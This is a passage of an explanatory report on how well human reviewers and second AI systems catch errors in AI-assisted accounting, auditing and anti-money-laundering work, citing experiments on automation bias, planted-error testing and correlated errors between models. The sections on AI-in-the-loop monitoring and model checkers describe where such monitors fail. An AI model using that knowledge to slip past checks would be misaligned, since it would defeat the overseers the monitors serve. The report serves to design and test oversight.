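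Loan staff did much worse in a small test of forged documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), three experienced underwriters or loan processors judged 132 financial PDFs without knowing that an AI tool had altered the identity details. Only 14 of their judgements (10.6%) raised a concern that the edits justified, and all 14 involved identifiers that didn't match one another. Nobody found an edit from the look of the page, which shows how little a reviewer can learn from a document's appearance. The researchers work for a company that sells fraud detection. The figure is also a poor guide to how often reviewers catch ordinary AI mistakes, because forgeries are designed to deceive.

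Bank staff also have trouble telling good advice from bad. In a 2024 European Commission study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and HR professionals choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

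The professionals were no more sceptical of the discriminatory model than of the fair one. They followed each in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing at random between two options would match a clear recommendation half the time, so they were hardly following the AI blindly.

Experience seems to help accountants review AI outputs. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and studied transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting software. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs even when the system had marked them as uncertain. A confidence threshold may therefore achieve little if it sends doubtful items to the most junior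 clerk.

### What earlier research on automation bias found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a clerk approves a false match. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate invoice in a list of passed items.

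*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment on errors of commission that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 46% of those cases correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

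Not every study finds such a strong effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on tasks like those they do at work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. The paper suggests many participants had no reason to review the advice properly.

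A controller can take only some comfort from this, because accounts payable clerks don't always work under the same conditions as those experts. They may check hundreds of similar items a day and hear from their manager only when the queue gets too long. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between research and practice. Nobody has published a catch rate for clerks who have reviewed AI invoice matches for a year.

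### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to start from it and look for confirmation. This anchoring probably explains much of what happened to the radiologists, who saw the same kind of images whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. In invoice matching, an anchored clerk sees that the supplier and total agree with the proposed order and never searches for a better match.

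Fluent text makes AI errors harder to catch because people often treat clumsy writing as a sign of careless work. Gaetano's *False info, real problems* lists reports from EY, KPMG and PwC that contained factual errors, some of which also had fake citations. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, argues that traditional reviews look for human errors such as misjudgement or a wrong calculation and are not designed to catch invented facts. It says an analytical review, which compares figures with expected values, would have exposed a $200 billion error in EY's report.

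An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested explanations of credit decisions on consumers, and its *Credit where credit is due* found that the effect depended on the type of error. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. The participants weren't bank staff, but a bank that adds explanations to its review screen should test them on both types of error.

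Attention also falls when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an AI system's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, a clerk reviewing its matches will see an error in every 200 instead of every 20, and may catch a smaller share of them just as the company becomes more confident in the process. The total number of errors that get through will probably still fall, but the review will contribute less than before.

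Time pressure reduces checking even when people know the risk. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned some participants about AI errors. The warning made them check source summaries more often but had no significant effect on maths problems. Some participants said they verified results less often because of the time limit, and some trusted AI's mathematical ability.

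Reviewers also have an incentive to approve, because approval is usually less work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In many accounting systems, approving a match takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right order, writing a note and perhaps calling the supplier.

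Loss of skill is the slowest of these mechanisms and has the least direct evidence. Today's senior accountants learned to recognise a strange accrual by preparing hundreds of accruals themselves. If AI prepares them from now on, future reviewers won't get that practice. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) proposes two experiments to test a related prediction, that automation lowers auditors' motivation and the quality of their later judgements.

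### When people reject correct answers

Reviewers can also make the output worse. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers flagged about 17 things that weren't errors for every 41 errors they caught. A clerk who wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 correct matches in the manufacturer's month adds 99 errors, about as many as the AI made.

Expertise can make people more likely to reject AI advice. Researchers who studied auditors argue in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that some experienced auditors discount AI-supported advice because it threatens their sense of expertise. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, adds that these auditors may be unfamiliar with AI. The researchers accept that some distrust is legitimate. A senior accountant who rejects an AI estimate may have noticed something the system missed, and only a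 comparison with the right answer can show whether the rejection was justified.

Research on courts, where judges often use risk scores, has found similar results. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people without them, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Another study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm, so the choice of reviewer can matter as much as the decision to have one.

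### Two failures of layered approval at Citibank

Banks often require several people to approve a payment. Two errors at Citibank, neither involving AI, got through such approvals and show why adding another reviewer may not help.

In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but also sent them the full principal, about $894 million of its own money. According to Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, staff had to enter the transaction in the loan software as a full repayment and direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank.

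Three people reviewed and approved the entry. The trial court's 2021 judgment identifies the person who entered the payment and the first checker as contractors from Wipro, and the final approver as a Citi manager, though the law firm describes all three as Citi employees. All three believed that changing one setting would keep the principal inside the bank, but the software required changes to three. The contractor who had entered the payment found the error the next day in a routine review. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won its right to the money only on appeal.

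The second error was an internal credit in April 2024. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that a sanctions filter had stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank cleared the payments, but they remained stuck, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

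The employee missed the resulting $81 trillion, and so did a second official responsible for checking the transaction before it went through the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citi told Lake (2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*) that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That may well be true, but those controls were separate from the two people who had looked at the transaction.

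The Revlon case shows that extra reviews add little if the reviewers share a false belief. Three reviewers who each catch 41% of errors would let through about 21% if they missed errors independently. If they all missed the same errors, 59% would get through, as with a single reviewer. In both incidents, someone found the error by looking at the bank's records after the transaction, in the second incident at account balances. The manufacturer would also gain more from comparing the month's payments with the total value of its purchase orders than from asking a third clerk to approve the same screen.

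### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

There is good evidence for showing reviewers the source. *FinGround* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which 24 financial analysts used an AI tool that answers questions about company filings and checks its own claims. The analysts strongly preferred references to the exact table cell over references to a paragraph, because they could verify a figure in seconds rather than minutes. They also valued messages that showed the source's figure next to a conflicting one in the answer. The analysts reported 27 errors that the tool's own checks had missed, and 56% of these involved calculated figures, which have no single source cell. For a calculated figure, the screen should show the inputs and the formula.

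An experiment on AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows why access to the source matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as transposed digits or a number from the wrong period.

| Source lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The paper notes that this isn't direct evidence about people, but a person who can't see the source faces the same problem.

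The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) builds on that idea but does not assume it works equally well in professional accounting. It warns that mandatory checks take scarce time, can become a formality, and may make people more attached to a mistaken first view. A sensible compromise is to have clerks re-perform a random sample of matches without the AI's answers and use the faster side-by-side check for the rest.

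Encouraging people to challenge the AI can also help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when told to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This is some of the best evidence available because it comes from real lending work. A general warning seems less reliable, since its effect in the Boston University experiment depended on the task. Specific prompts, such as "check whether this supplier has a second open order", may work better. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, said in The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* that software can prompt staff to check particular items instead of accepting a finished output.

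The case for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. Time pressure reduces checking, and a clerk with 30 seconds per invoice can't open the documents. The limit should therefore be based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes four minutes, a clerk with six hours for reviews can do 90 a day. A manager who assigns 400 is in effect choosing a weaker form of review.

Requiring reasons only for corrections can backfire, because it adds effort to rejecting an output but not to approving it. The 2,784 participants corrected less in that situation. It is better to require a short piece of evidence for both decisions, such as the order line that the clerk compared. Wiles and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to put more effort into a judgement when they expect someone to evaluate it. They recommend naming one person accountable for each AI agent's work, and setting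 minimum review standards so that asking for a second opinion doesn't replace careful checking.

Rotating reviewers might help, but there is no comparable evidence that it does. A new reviewer may notice a pattern that a colleague has stopped seeing, but rotation would not have helped at Citibank if the replacement had believed the same thing about the software. Rotation can also replace an experienced reviewer with someone who doesn't know the suppliers.

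### Why override rates can mislead

Many companies track how often reviewers change the AI's output, because the system records it automatically. Suppose two reviewers at the manufacturer each check the same 10,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches corrected | 90 | 30 |
| Right matches wrongly changed | 0 | 60 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
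| Errors left | 10 | 130 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, but the careless one leaves more errors than the AI made. The rate also depends on how many errors the AI makes. If a better model makes only 20 errors, the careful reviewer's override rate falls to about 0.2%, which could be mistaken for growing complacency. The same fall would be real complacency if the model still made 100 errors.

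In the *FinGround* trial, the override rate stayed between 5.8% and 6.3% each week, which the researchers interpreted as stable alert fatigue. That is reasonable for a four-week trial, but a steady rate can't show how many errors the analysts missed. The 27 missed errors reported in the trial include only those an analyst noticed.

### Estimating the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure the catch rate directly if it knows which outputs are wrong. Someone outside the review team takes matches with known correct answers, changes some to resemble real AI mistakes, and puts them all into the normal queue without telling the reviewers which items they are. After the review, the company counts how many errors the reviewers caught and removes the rest before they reach the accounts or a bank. It should keep a register of every planted item and make it impossible for a planted invoice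 to be paid.

Suppose the manufacturer plants 50 errors and the clerks catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. With 120 caught out of 200, it narrows to about 53% to 67%. Small monthly tests are still useful if the company combines the results, and they can quickly identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. If the clerks corrected 54 real errors and catch 60% of the errors they see, they probably saw about 90, which leaves about 36 uncorrected. Because the catch rate is itself an estimate from 50 planted items, the number remaining could be about 20 to 65. If the clerks see only exceptions, this estimate leaves out errors in the passed items.

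The estimated catch rate depends on which errors are planted. Suppose clerks catch 90% of transposed digits but 20% of matches to the wrong order from the right supplier. If half of the planted errors are of each kind, the measured catch rate is 55%. If 80% of the AI's real mistakes are wrong orders and the rest are transposed digits, the true rate is 34%. The company should draw its planted errors from mistakes the AI has actually made and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

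Missing items are especially hard to test for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. Together, the systems missed seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. To test for omissions, the manufacturer could remove an accrual from a copy of the month's list and see whether the reviewer notices.

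Planted errors also change the review they are meant to measure. Planting 50 errors in 10,000 matches that already contain 100 real ones raises the error rate from 1% to 1.5%, and clerks who know about the programme may look more carefully. If the company plants errors every month, that extra care is a benefit. If it runs one announced test a year, the result will probably overstate the normal catch rate.

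A test that compares reviewers or screen designs should give everyone the same errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave machine-learning researchers the same AI-written paper with 36 inserted errors and an hour to find them. The manufacturer could use this method to compare its current screen with one that shows the source documents. It should also include some correct but unusual matches, because otherwise a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

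### Does mandatory human review give false assurance?

Critics of mandatory human oversight argue that it can make a process look safer than it is. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists common misconceptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). These include the assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment with bankers and HR staff that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

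Overestimating how many errors reviewers catch can lead a company to accept an AI system that makes too many. Suppose the manufacturer can tolerate 20 wrong matches a month. It accepts a system that makes 100 because it believes its clerks will catch 90% of them, leaving 10. If the clerks actually catch 41%, 59 remain. Without clerks, the company would have known that 100 errors were too many and might have kept the fixed rule. A manager may also blame a clerk for an error that no one could have seen on the screen. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, has warned about nominal approval, as a later section explains.

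Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from poorly designed reviews. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework in which a company defines how overseers assess risk, how they decide, and what they can do. In its example of an AI system that evaluates job applicants, the person overseeing an individual case can ignore the AI and assess the applicant independently, while those overseeing the whole system can stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that overseers should know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and have the relevant information when they decide. It adds that their careers shouldn't suffer if overriding the system slows down the work.

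The evidence partly supports this reply. The loan officers in Arizona State University's experiment improved when someone encouraged them to question the AI, and a review that catches 41% of errors still reduces the number that get through. But a good design doesn't guarantee an effective review, and its effects may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits. A company therefore has to repeat its planted-error tests and use the measured catch rate to decide how many AI errors it can accept. If the rate stays at 10% after better screens and training, the company should stop counting the review as a safeguard and spend the money on another control.

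## Can a second AI system take over part of the review?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. An agent in accounts payable might open a supplier's email, read the invoice, find the order, query a price and post the result before a clerk has seen any of it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. It said that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as the use of agents grows, and that effective monitoring may sometimes require another AI agent.

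The manufacturer would face the same problem. If its agent took 20 steps for each of its 10,000 monthly invoices and a clerk spent ten seconds on each step, watching the agent would take about 560 hours a month.

The FSB's draft describes AI-in-the-loop, an arrangement in which AI monitors the work and people respond to its alerts. The final guidance, from October, calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

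People can also review the rules an AI proposes instead of individual transactions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, too many for analysts to read. Its agent proposes a few new detection rules, and analysts approve every one before it goes live. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, partly because of this system.

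### COSO's four alternatives to human review

Emett and colleagues list four approaches besides human-in-the-loop review. They advise companies to combine approaches according to the risk, the purpose of the control and the complexity of the system.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can miss | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | Wrong answers on prepared cases | Errors on live documents unlike the test cases | Choose the cases, work out the right answers and set the pass mark |
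| Multi-model validation | Items on which two systems disagree | Errors that both systems make | Resolve disagreements and check a sample of agreements |
| Data analytics monitoring | Unusual totals, volumes or trends | Small errors and errors that cancel out | Set the limits and investigate alerts |
| Third-party validation | Weaknesses in design or testing that the company overlooked | Faults that arise after the validation | Confirm that it covers the company's own version and use |

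Performance testing can reveal only the kinds of errors its cases cover. A test on 500 old invoices from suppliers that bill monthly would not have revealed COSO's missing accrual. Someone has to think of a supplier that changes its billing cycle and add that case. Testing also does not correct errors in live output, so the company still needs another way to find them.

Monitoring with data analytics works best for detecting sudden changes. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains its sales forecasting model or restores an earlier version if the forecasts miss actual sales by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row. Emett and colleagues warn that ongoing monitoring alone may not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, and also recommend separate periodic evaluations. For example, if an AI system overstates accruals by slightly more each month, each month's figure will look normal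 compared with the previous month's.

Third-party validation is most useful for high-risk systems and for vendor systems that a company can't inspect. But a certificate issued before the vendor replaced its model is weak evidence about the new one.

Multi-model validation comes closest to replacing a reviewer because it can cover every output. Emett and colleagues present it as a way for generative AI to help govern generative AI, provided the models are independent.

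### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the manufacturer's AI gets 1% of 10,000 matches wrong, and a second system checks every match. If the second system misses a tenth of the 100 errors, 10 remain, or 0.1% of all matches.

Now suppose the checker makes half of the same errors itself. It accepts all 50 of those because its answer agrees with the first system's. It also misses a tenth of the other 50, so 55 errors remain, or 0.55%. In general, the share of outputs that are still wrong is

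p × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where p is the first system's error rate, s is the share of its errors that the checker repeats, and m is the share of the other errors that the checker misses.

| Share of errors the checker repeats | Errors left if it misses 10% of the others | Errors left if it misses 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 25% | About 33 | About 26 |
| 50% | 55 | About 51 |
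| 75% | About 78 | About 75 |

When the two systems make many of the same errors, a more careful checker barely helps. A third system that misses the same errors barely helps either, because at least 50 errors would still get through in the 50% case.

A checker that leaves 55 of the 100 errors may still be worth having, because human reviewers would leave 59 at the 41% catch rate in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. The checker also gives people less to review. If it wrongly disputes 2% of the 9,900 correct matches, clerks receive 198 false alarms and 45 real errors. Reviewing these 243 matches at $6 each costs about $1,460, compared with $60,000 for all 10,000. The figure of 55 assumes that the clerks correct every error they receive. If they correct 90%, about 60 errors remain.

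The company can estimate what share of errors the checker misses by running it on mistakes that people have already found in the first system's work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues against using artificial errors instead, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still accept the ones the first system tends to make. In the example, a test on transposed digits might suggest that the checker misses 10% of errors when it really misses 55%.

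Two models can also make the same error because they share an input. If scanning software misreads an 8 on an invoice as a 3, and both models work from the extracted text, they will give the same wrong price however different they are. The checker should read the original image.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

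*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure. When models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because the vote included some much weaker models, one of which scored 57.7%.

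Disagreement among the models was more informative than their vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but all 15 were right on only 31%. A company that sent every disagreement to a person would have caught nearly all the errors, but people would have had to review about two-thirds of the questions. The models answered from memory, whereas an invoice matcher works from documents, so gaps in knowledge should matter less for it and misread documents more.

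These percentages cover only cases where both models were wrong. A company also needs to know how often the checker is wrong when the first system is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the correlation between the errors of models that judged which of two answers was better. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. It was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. At that correlation and those error rates, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. This is close to the one-half assumed in the invoice example, although comparing two answers is a different task from matching an invoice.

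Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, using the same correction that is applied to samples with grouped errors. By this measure, the three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten smaller models is equivalent to 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones.

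A second AI system may be even less useful for checking estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If one AI system drafts an estimate of bad debts and another model produces a similar figure, the agreement is little evidence that the estimate is right. A credit manager's separate estimate would probably be better evidence.

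### Can one model judge another's work?

A company should at least avoid having a model check its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even without knowing which model had produced the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking worked best between different model families. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Checking helped most with maths and logic, which suggests a model will be more useful for reviewing an interest calculation than a judgement about a contract.

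Choosing another provider may not be enough. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as within one (0.40). Lu and colleagues used smaller, older models, so their result may not apply to today's best systems. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones (0.07), but adding small models to a panel didn't always help. A panel of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11.

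Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus. The mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, which is too many for a high-risk control with no other check.

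A checker may become less effective as the first system improves. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checker can easily catch. Stronger models make fewer of these, so a larger share of their errors is hard to spot. The company should therefore measure the checker's miss rate again after upgrading the first system.

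The evidence for AI judges is strongest when they grade work against detailed criteria. In *MBABench* (2026), a model graded financial spreadsheets, some with deliberate errors, and largely agreed with experts. In one case, it spotted typed-in numbers that would become wrong if the start date changed. Manrique and colleagues found that an AI judge ranked models in nearly the same order as legal experts did. But a judge can rank models correctly on average and still miss many of the individual errors that a controller needs to find.

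*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers AI in finance, calls AI judges "necessary but not sufficient". It recommends comparing their scores with human scores for the same examples and having experts recheck them periodically. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels of judges that approve the same false claims. When the risk of a shared error is high, it has the approved claim checked against source documents. A company could likewise check source documents when two models agree on a large payment.

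### Comparing a model with a fixed check

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule. The manufacturer could use three such checks:

- A recalculation multiplies quantity by price and compares the result with the invoice total. It can't detect a correctly calculated invoice for goods that never arrived.
- A ledger balance test confirms that total debits equal total credits. An expense in the wrong account passes because the totals still agree.
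- A three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. It detects missing deliveries but can't be used for a lawyer's bill, which has no delivery record.

These checks don't tend to err in the same ways as a language model, but they can miss its mistakes if they use figures it has misread. If the AI reads 500 valves as 50 and a total of $9,000 as $900, the recalculated total still matches. The order and delivery figures should therefore come directly from the company's own records.

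*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) compared fixed rules with language models on the financial statements of 43 large US companies. Each test statement was correct or contained one altered figure.

| Checker | Altered statements flagged | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
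| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 language models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. A checker that flags everything saves no work, since a person still has to read every statement. Much of the problem came from the test's instructions, which listed simplified sums, while the statements left out some lines. For example, GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the statement didn't show. Better instructions might prevent many of these false alarms, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.

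Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also inflated. Some altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole numbers. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79%, still with no false alarms.

The fixed rules caught every mismatch between statements but only 14% of inconsistencies between years, because few rules covered those. The size of an error made little difference, since a rule that doesn't cover a figure will miss any error in it, whether 0.5% or 20%. When Panda doubled the number of rules to 30, the larger set caught every error but also flagged every correct statement, for the same reason as the language models.

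It is usually best to run the fixed checks first and use a model for what they can't cover. Suppose fixed checks catch 60 of the manufacturer's 100 errors, including 60% of those that both models make. Of the remaining 40, the second model repeats 20 and misses two of the others, which leaves 22 errors instead of the 55 that would remain without the fixed checks. In its draft, the FSB similarly advises that comparing outputs is most helpful when the alternative comes from different data or methods.

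### The case for machines checking machines

KPMG expects "a gradual shift" from heavy reliance on human review to more automated, AI-centric controls as companies gain confidence in the models. The main argument for this shift is that AI can check more items than people can. KPMG reports that some finance departments already use AI agents to audit every employee expense report, whereas people used to check only small samples.

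Christina Ho, the former PCAOB board member, wants audits to work the same way. She told The Daily Upside that her firm, Oath CPAs, aims for "machine checking machine", with a person who remains accountable. The firm tests all of a client's transactions and follows its monthly or quarterly closes to find problems earlier. A partner who is a CPA signs the opinion. Ho has a business interest in this argument, since Oath says it charges 25% less than traditional firms. She names AI hallucinations and automation bias as her biggest concerns, and suggests that finance chiefs ask their auditors how they know the AI's output is correct.

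The coverage argument is sound because even a flawed checker that reviews every match finds far more errors than a small sample does. In the earlier example, a clerk who checked a random 5% of the passed matches corrected about two of the 40 errors among them. A second model that repeats half of those errors and misses a tenth of the rest would flag 18.

However, a second model can check every invoice and still miss the errors it shares with the first. If both models misread a supplier's new template in the same way, they will agree on all 300 of its invoices, and the log will show that the company checked every one. Agreement between the models could also make a clerk less likely to open the documents. The manufacturer therefore still needs people to re-perform a random sample of the matches on which the models agree, without seeing either model's answer. This sample is the only one of these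 checks that can show how many errors the models share.

The other objection concerns accountability. KPMG reports that SEC accounting staff still consider human judgment essential, and under the FSB's draft, firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Ho's model formally meets this requirement because a partner signs, but a signature means little if the signer knows only that two systems agreed. At the manufacturer, the controller should see the checker's measured miss rate and the results of the random sample, and have the authority to stop automatic posting. No one person should be able to change the settings of both systems, since that person could make the first pay a false invoice and the second approve it.

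## How are AI decisions on money-laundering alerts checked?

Most of the money-laundering alerts that banks' software raises are false alarms, so banks have a strong reason to let AI close them. But nobody normally looks again at an alert that was wrongly closed, just as nobody normally rechecks a wrong invoice match that the system passes.

### From a monitoring rule to a suspicious activity report

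Suppose a café in the United States deposits $9,500 in cash on each of five days within two weeks. Banks there must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and criminals sometimes split deposits to stay below that limit. One of the bank's rules detects this pattern and raises an alert.

| Stage | The café's alert | What AI can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A rule flags the five deposits | Score customers and transactions by risk | Sets and tests the rule |
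| Triage (Level 1) | Are these deposits normal for this café? | Compare them with the café's history, then recommend or decide whether to close the alert | Decides, approves the AI's recommendation or checks a sample later |
| Investigation (Level 2) | Where did the cash come from, and where did it go? | Collect account histories, identity documents, login data and earlier alerts | Weighs the evidence and decides whether to report |
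| Reporting | The bank sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities | Draft the report | Approves and files it |

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes triage as a choice between dismissing an alert, continuing to monitor the customer and escalating. An analyst might dismiss an alert about a café's cash deposits if the café always takes more cash in the summer, but would probably escalate it if the café opened last month and has few customers.

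### Why a wrong closure costs more than a needless investigation

The research firm Datos Insights estimated in 2023 that 90% to 95% of alerts were false positives, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). In *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, describes a global bank that monitors more than a billion transactions a month and filed over 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025. After the bank moved from fixed rules to machine learning, false positives fell by 60% and it detected two to four times as much suspicious activity.

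A needless investigation wastes an analyst's time and may delay an innocent customer's payment. A wrongly closed alert can let a crime continue and put the bank in breach of its duty to report. This mistake is also hard to discover later because the money launderer won't report it, unlike a supplier who is missing a payment.

The expected-loss rule from the earlier section roughly indicates when a second check is worthwhile. Suppose an AI system wrongly closes 0.2% of the alerts it handles, and an analyst's check costs $20 and catches 80% of wrong closures. Checking every closure pays for itself if a wrong closure costs more than $12,500 on average. However, nobody knows this cost. Victims of the crime bear much of it, and a fine may come years later or not at all.

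Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an AI system that reviews money-laundering alerts. If 95% of alerts are false, a system that closed every alert would be right 95% of the time but would miss every truly suspicious one. The bank needs to know what share of the truly suspicious alerts the system closes.

The share of alerts that prove suspicious, often called the yield, doesn't show how many suspicious accounts a system misses either. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on the first month of an AI system that looks for money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302 and the yield rose from 61% to over 89%, so the three analysts were finding about 270 suspicious accounts a month instead of about 130. That is a large improvement, but the yield covers only accounts that the system flagged.

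### Which decisions have banks automated?

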